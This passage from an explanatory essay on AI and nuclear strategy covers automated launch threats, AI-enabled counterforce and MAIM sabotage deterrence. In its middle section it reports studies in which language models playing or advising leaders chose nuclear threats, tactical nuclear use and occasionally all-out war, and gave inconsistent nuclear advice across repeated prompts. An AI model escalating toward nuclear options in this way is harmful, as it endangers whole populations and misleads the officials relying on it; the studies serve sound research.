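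People made every decision in this incident, so a promise to keep humans in control would not have prevented the mistake. It was not a nuclear alert, and the officials who checked the evidence stopped the operation. In 1979 officers had rejected NORAD's false display by comparing it with data straight from the satellites and radars. In this case the chatbot had merged the sources before most readers saw the result, so someone had to go back to the originals to find the error.

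A year before CNN's story, Shanahan recommended that US leaders require disclosure whenever an assessment supporting nuclear options used generative AI. Such disclosure might have prompted an earlier check on the ship. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### Threats that leave something to chance

In all these cases a loss of human control is a defect, but Schelling also described a use for it. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because the country making the threat would suffer terribly if it carried it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government takes a step that might lead to war through events it does not fully control. The rival then has reason to fear war even if it doubts that the government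 would ever choose it.

Suppose a disputed territory is worth 10 units to one government and 4 to its rival, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Neither would deliberately accept that loss to gain the territory. But a crisis with a 5 per cent chance of war carries an expected loss of 5 for each side, which the first government might accept and its rival would not. If the territory is worth 10 to both, neither gives way at 5 per cent, and the contest continues until the risk passes 10 per cent or war breaks out.

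An automated launch system fits this logic because its owner could plausibly claim not to control the decision. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea in *Out of the Loop*, a 2025 paper based on survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. The experiments used a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia to compare nuclear threats backed by automated launch with threats that were ambiguous or left people in control. Automation could make a threat more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, considers the finding troubling for crisis stability.

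The respondents judged an imaginary threat and could accept the description of the launch system as true. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off. The Soviet Union never tried this with Perimeter, which it kept secret.

A believable threat may also fail in a more dangerous way, by giving the rival a reason to strike first instead of backing down. An automated threat deliberately increases the chance of a mistaken attack, and the rival has that reason if the chance passes the limit in Schelling's first model.

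### Language models in simulated crises

Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

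In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert. Both sides did so in 95 per cent of games, though this does not mean that they used nuclear weapons. The table counts the 14 times that each model played a side, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
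|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

Of the three all-out wars, Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2's two both resulted from the accident rule, although it had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one and a final nuclear warning in the other. Two of the three wars occurred in a scenario about fear of a first strike, which is close to Schelling's original problem, but three cases are too few to give a rate.

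GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler method on a much larger scale. Their August 2026 benchmark tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

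The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation answers. The lowest share was ERNIE's and the highest was GLM's, both Chinese models. Almost all of these choices were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use seems to conflict with Payne's results. This is partly because his games averaged about 16 turns and gave each player repeated chances to use a nuclear weapon. But a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 independent turns would produce nuclear use in only about 28 per cent of games. The rest of the gap probably reflects the rules and the opponents. Payne's models were playing to win against a rival that was also escalating, while the benchmark asked for a single recommendation. Both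 studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap.

The benchmark also shows how unstable the advice can be. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43 per cent of cases, and in 24 per cent the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real policies. Sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

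The lack of real stakes affects these studies differently from war games with people. Human players may be reckless because nobody will die, but a language model has nothing at stake even in a real crisis. Its answer may instead depend on the prompt, including whether it reads like a game. The simulations are therefore useful for finding advice that varies with a deadline, a country's name or simple repetition. They cannot show how likely a president would be to use nuclear weapons after consulting a model. Neither study included human decision-makers, so neither shows how often officials would escalate in the same scenarios or whether they would follow the model's advice.

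## 2017 to 2026: the AI race and the fear of losing the power to retaliate

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy, even those in underground silos or on submarines and trucks. Greater accuracy also reduces the number of deaths from an attack, because a missile that lands within metres of a silo can carry a much smaller warhead. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on their work to suggest that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

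In a 2006 paper, the same two authors planned a hypothetical US surprise attack on Russia and assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets, according to Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* They assumed that Russian forces were at low alert and that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond.

Since 2025, strategists and AI researchers have debated a stronger claim, that the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead so large that its holder could defeat or coerce every rival, including by removing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The argument usually starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. A country with millions of AI systems working as engineers might develop weapons faster than its rivals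 could counter them.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the stakes of the AI race depend on whether countries can still retaliate with nuclear weapons afterward. If they can, a United States that lost the race would be less able to win distant proxy wars but could still deter an invasion. If they can't, the winner could dictate terms to everyone else. An attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying the weapons, stopping the launch order from reaching them, or intercepting the missiles in flight. Success at any of these would raise Q, the chance in Schelling's first model that a surprise attack works.

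### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Pimpale's case relies more on cheaper hardware than on new physics. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, since much of the cost is engineering, testing and paperwork. In certain conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that satellite radar can detect. In clear weather, satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine within about 200 metres of the surface. Both methods would locate a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to take over the tracking. The same radar satellites could also search for missile trucks.

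Software could help sooner, because the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI could use them to narrow down where a launcher might be. An attacker would have to bombard that whole area, so a smaller area would use up less of its limited stock of warheads. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

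Winter-Levy and Lalwani still doubt that AI will expose every weapon. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Navies can also use decoys, such as underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Horowitz adds that underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI. The US Navy tracked noisy Soviet submarines well for periods between the 1960s and 1980s, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

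Mobile launchers on land are hard to hit because, as Horowitz points out, they can move while their position is being sent to the attacking forces and while the missiles are in flight. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after a missile's 30-minute flight. A 10-minute flight from a submarine would reduce the distance to about 7 kilometres and the area to a ninth, but the attacker would still have to destroy that whole area or keep correcting the missile's aim. The defender can make this harder with nets over roads, dummy vehicles and faster trucks, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

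Mobile launchers and submarines are much easier to find in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. An attacker therefore has a reason to strike before the defender can disperse its forces, and the pressure to strike first could be greatest in the opening hours of a crisis.

### Disabling command systems

An attacker may only need to delay retaliation, because launch on warning requires several steps to be completed within minutes. Pimpale argues that vulnerabilities of the kind Anthropic's Mythos model has found could let an attacker confuse or slow a warning system, though he thinks an outright takeover is unlikely. Killing a country's leaders would also force a switch to backup commanders, which could take tens of minutes.

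The attacker would face many separate systems, some of them hardly digital. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. The attacker would also need lasting access to secret networks, and the defender could discover that access at any time and treat it as the start of a war. Because of this risk, nobody could rehearse the attack on the real target, and a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the network.

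Even a successful attack on command systems leaves the weapons intact. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same situation. Winter-Levy therefore sees cyberattacks mainly as a way to gain time to find and destroy the weapons.

### Missile defence

The usual objection to missile defence is its cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. Pimpale argues that AI could reverse this ratio for the country in the lead, and gives the example of a $100,000 interceptor against a missile that still costs $1 million. That would require the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts a tenfold fall in the same article, which would only make the two prices equal.

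Another problem with interceptors in orbit is that only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, the 100,000 space-based interceptors that Pimpale envisions could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. Such a defence would fail against a full Russian attack but might stop the missiles that survived a first strike, which is the danger Kent and his colleagues saw in partial defences.

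In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country whose missiles can no longer reach their targets can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, for example by torpedo or by smuggling them into a city in advance. He thinks AGI is unlikely to make cities invulnerable, and that a state able to destroy even some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade.

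### The years between a design and a working system

AI might design a sensor network in weeks, but people and machines would still have to build, launch and test it. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to make a first strike possible. He accepts that AI eventually stops speeding up research, because engineers have to wait for experimental results. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous.

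Rivals would see the satellites being launched and could spend those years adding warheads, digging tunnels or sabotaging the project. Pimpale replies that the leader's better AI could let it answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent the next. But a net over a road takes much less time to install than a satellite constellation, so faster research may not be enough.

A country could use better software for analysing existing intelligence to find launchers without building anything its rivals could see, so they might not know they needed to respond. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI creates advantages faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, those states go through periods when their forces are vulnerable. But armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly, and they would have particular reason to test anything a nuclear attack depended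 on.

### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.97 per cent chance against each launcher.

Missile defence makes the task easier. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten, the chance that no missile gets through rises from 13 to 82 per cent.

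These figures assume that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but one cause could affect many launchers at once, which can help the attacker. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a single failure in the defender's command system blocks every launch order, the chance of no retaliation rises from 13 to about 57 per cent, even without missile defence.

A shared cause can also ruin the attack. Suppose the attacker's tracking software has a 99 per cent chance of locating all 200 launchers correctly and a 1 per cent chance that a single deception makes it wrong about all of them. The average number of survivors is still two, and the chance of complete success is now 99 per cent, but a failed attack leaves all 200 launchers intact. Since nobody can test such an attack in advance, a president could not be sure which of these calculations applied.

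The number of surviving weapons needed to deter an attack is a political judgement. Most academic theorists hold that a few are enough, because losing even a few cities would be a catastrophe. US policy has long given more weight to damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who took the second view might be tempted to attack even if several enemy weapons would survive.

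### Two reasons to attack

The country in the lead might attack because its advantage could disappear. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state with AGI might try to conquer its rivals before they developed their own. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it. A country attacking today would also risk relying on hundreds or thousands of warheads to all work as planned. Still, if a rival would soon catch up, waiting would mean losing the opportunity.

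The country that is behind has a different reason to attack. It might strike the leader's data centres or chip supply to prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have gone to war before out of fear that a rival would gain such an advantage. They also give three reasons to doubt that this would happen: politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may fail to stop the rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

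A rough calculation shows how much the case for attacking a rival's AI programme depends on what leaders believe. Suppose that, for the country that is behind, nuclear war would be a loss of 100 units and domination by its rival a loss of 60. If its leaders see a 20 per cent chance of domination, the expected loss from waiting is 12. They might then accept up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war to carry out an attack that was certain to stop the rival's programme. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the limit would fall to 6 per cent. If they put the chance of domination at 2 per cent, even an attack certain to succeed would justify no more than a 1.2 per cent risk of war. The rival's actual progress affects the calculation only through the leaders' beliefs about it.

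A government can therefore provoke an attack by boasting about a lead it does not have. A frightened rival may instead make its own forces more dangerous. Pimpale expects threatened states to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib write that such states might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone stops them at regular intervals. These measures make a mistaken launch more likely, so crisis stability could get worse even if nuclear deterrence survives the AI race.

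### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement that they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the argument, which runs as follows:

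1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, possibly including their nuclear forces.
2. The rivals could not trust a promise that it would hold back.
3. They can sabotage its project, because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, most AI companies have lax security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
4. They will therefore threaten to do so, first by covert interference, then by open cyberattacks and finally by physical attacks on data centres.

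MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters an attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, states instead threaten an AI project before anyone has used its results. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but in the usual terms of nuclear strategy, MAIM is mostly a threat of preventive attack.

Critics first asked what would trigger the sabotage. The proposed threshold is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. *Refining MAIM*, written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argues that this stage might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds. They add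 that deterrence can work without a precise line, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas the move from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them would happen gradually inside a company. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this change may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents.

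A state therefore needs to see what its rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard this is. Data centres are large, but it is hard to tell from outside what their chips are doing. A country can also use data centres abroad, and better algorithms let it do more with the same chips. Poor information could lead a state to attack needlessly or too late.

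RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned of premature attacks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage*, their 2025 response to the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They favour inspections and open discussion of thresholds to reduce the risk. Their argument is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that states would know enough to carry out the threat safely.

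The RAND researchers also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A government that continues its AI project loses it only if the sabotage succeeds, so it has a chance of keeping what it would certainly lose by giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if a rival continued, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. Harsher sabotage would address the objection more directly, because the rival could lose more than its project, but it would also be more likely to start a war.

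Making AI projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage would create a similar problem, because MAIM would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a company that leaves its systems open to foreign governments also leaves them open to thieves, so states would have to accept a risk of theft to preserve the threat of limited sabotage.

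### Guarantees between rivals

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and is inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race or attack.

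A country can build resilience alone, but restraint requires evidence that the other side is complying. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suggests in Perry World House's volume that the United States and China could agree on human oversight of AI, on protecting the most capable systems from theft and on keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Inspectors could start with computing hardware, because advanced chips come from few factories and large data centres are easy to spot. They would try to account for how each country uses its chips and to reduce the part they cannot explain, which he calls "dark compute".

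Brundage admits that knowing where the chips are would not be enough. Their owners may conceal who controls them, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms let them do more. Even if inspectors could account for 95 per cent of a country's computing, the danger from the rest would depend on how much computing a breakthrough required, which could fall after the treaty was signed. He thinks it infeasible to check every smaller AI system, and notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

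The country in the lead may also refuse to sign a treaty. Pimpale argues that it has no incentive to join one that benefits only the other side, and that arms control has worked only when both sides had something to give up. The leading country might still agree if its leaders feared a preventive attack or doubted that their lead would last.

If a country broke such an agreement, Brundage would want it to face export controls, sanctions and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He acknowledges that this may look close to the preventive strikes he wants to avoid, but says it differs because the country would have violated a defined standard. The accused government would have to accept that the evidence was sound and that the other side was not using the rules as a pretext for attack.
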